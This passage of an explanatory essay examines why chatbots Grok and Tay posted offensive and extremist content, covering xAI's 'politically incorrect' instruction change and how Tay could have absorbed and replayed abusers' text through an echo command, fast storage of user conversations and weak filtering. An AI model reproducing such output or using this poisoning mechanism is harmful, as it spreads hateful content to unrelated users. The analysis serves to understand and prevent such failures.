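Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thought that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathered had all probably played a role. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, which makes them hard to explain as imitation of the immediate conversation.

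xAI's statement may be right about what changed on 7 July and still leave out where some of the words came from. An instruction to match an extremist's tone will produce worse results from a model that has read a lot of extremist text. For the same reason, finding Tay's vulnerability would not by itself have shown where its unprompted tweets came from.

### What Tay would have needed

Tay could repeat to strangers on 23 March what its abusers had typed that day only if Microsoft's system took in users' text quickly, used it in replies to everyone, and failed to filter it out.

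Speed is the hardest of these to judge. Users of 4chan's /pol/ board had the instructions for the echo command for only the four hours and 25 minutes before Tay's last tweet. If Microsoft had updated Tay overnight, nothing they dictated could have affected its replies to other users in that time. With a delay of an hour, what they dictated could have affected about the last 20,000 tweets at Tay's average rate, and with a delay of four hours, only about the last 2,500. The abuse that began with the first /pol/ thread had a little over ten hours to take effect.

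A program can add a line to a searchable store in moments, so Tay could have reused stored text after even the shortest delay. Microsoft is much less likely to have retrained a model several times on launch day.

Sharing would have been easy, since Garvan's bot and XiaoIce both did it. If Microsoft had given Tay a store like XiaoIce's and kept it up to date, Tay would have met this condition.

Whatever checks Microsoft ran on Tay's output let through tweets calling for genocide. If Microsoft used the same checks to decide which conversations to store, they would also have let such calls through. But Tay's engineers may have filtered conversations before storing them, as XiaoIce's engineers did. They could also have had people review new text before Tay used it, which would have caught most of the abuse but been hard to do in an evening.

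A bot as simple as Garvan's could have met all three conditions without anyone planning it. Microsoft could have prevented Tay from meeting them with one routine decision, such as updating its stored conversations only once a week.
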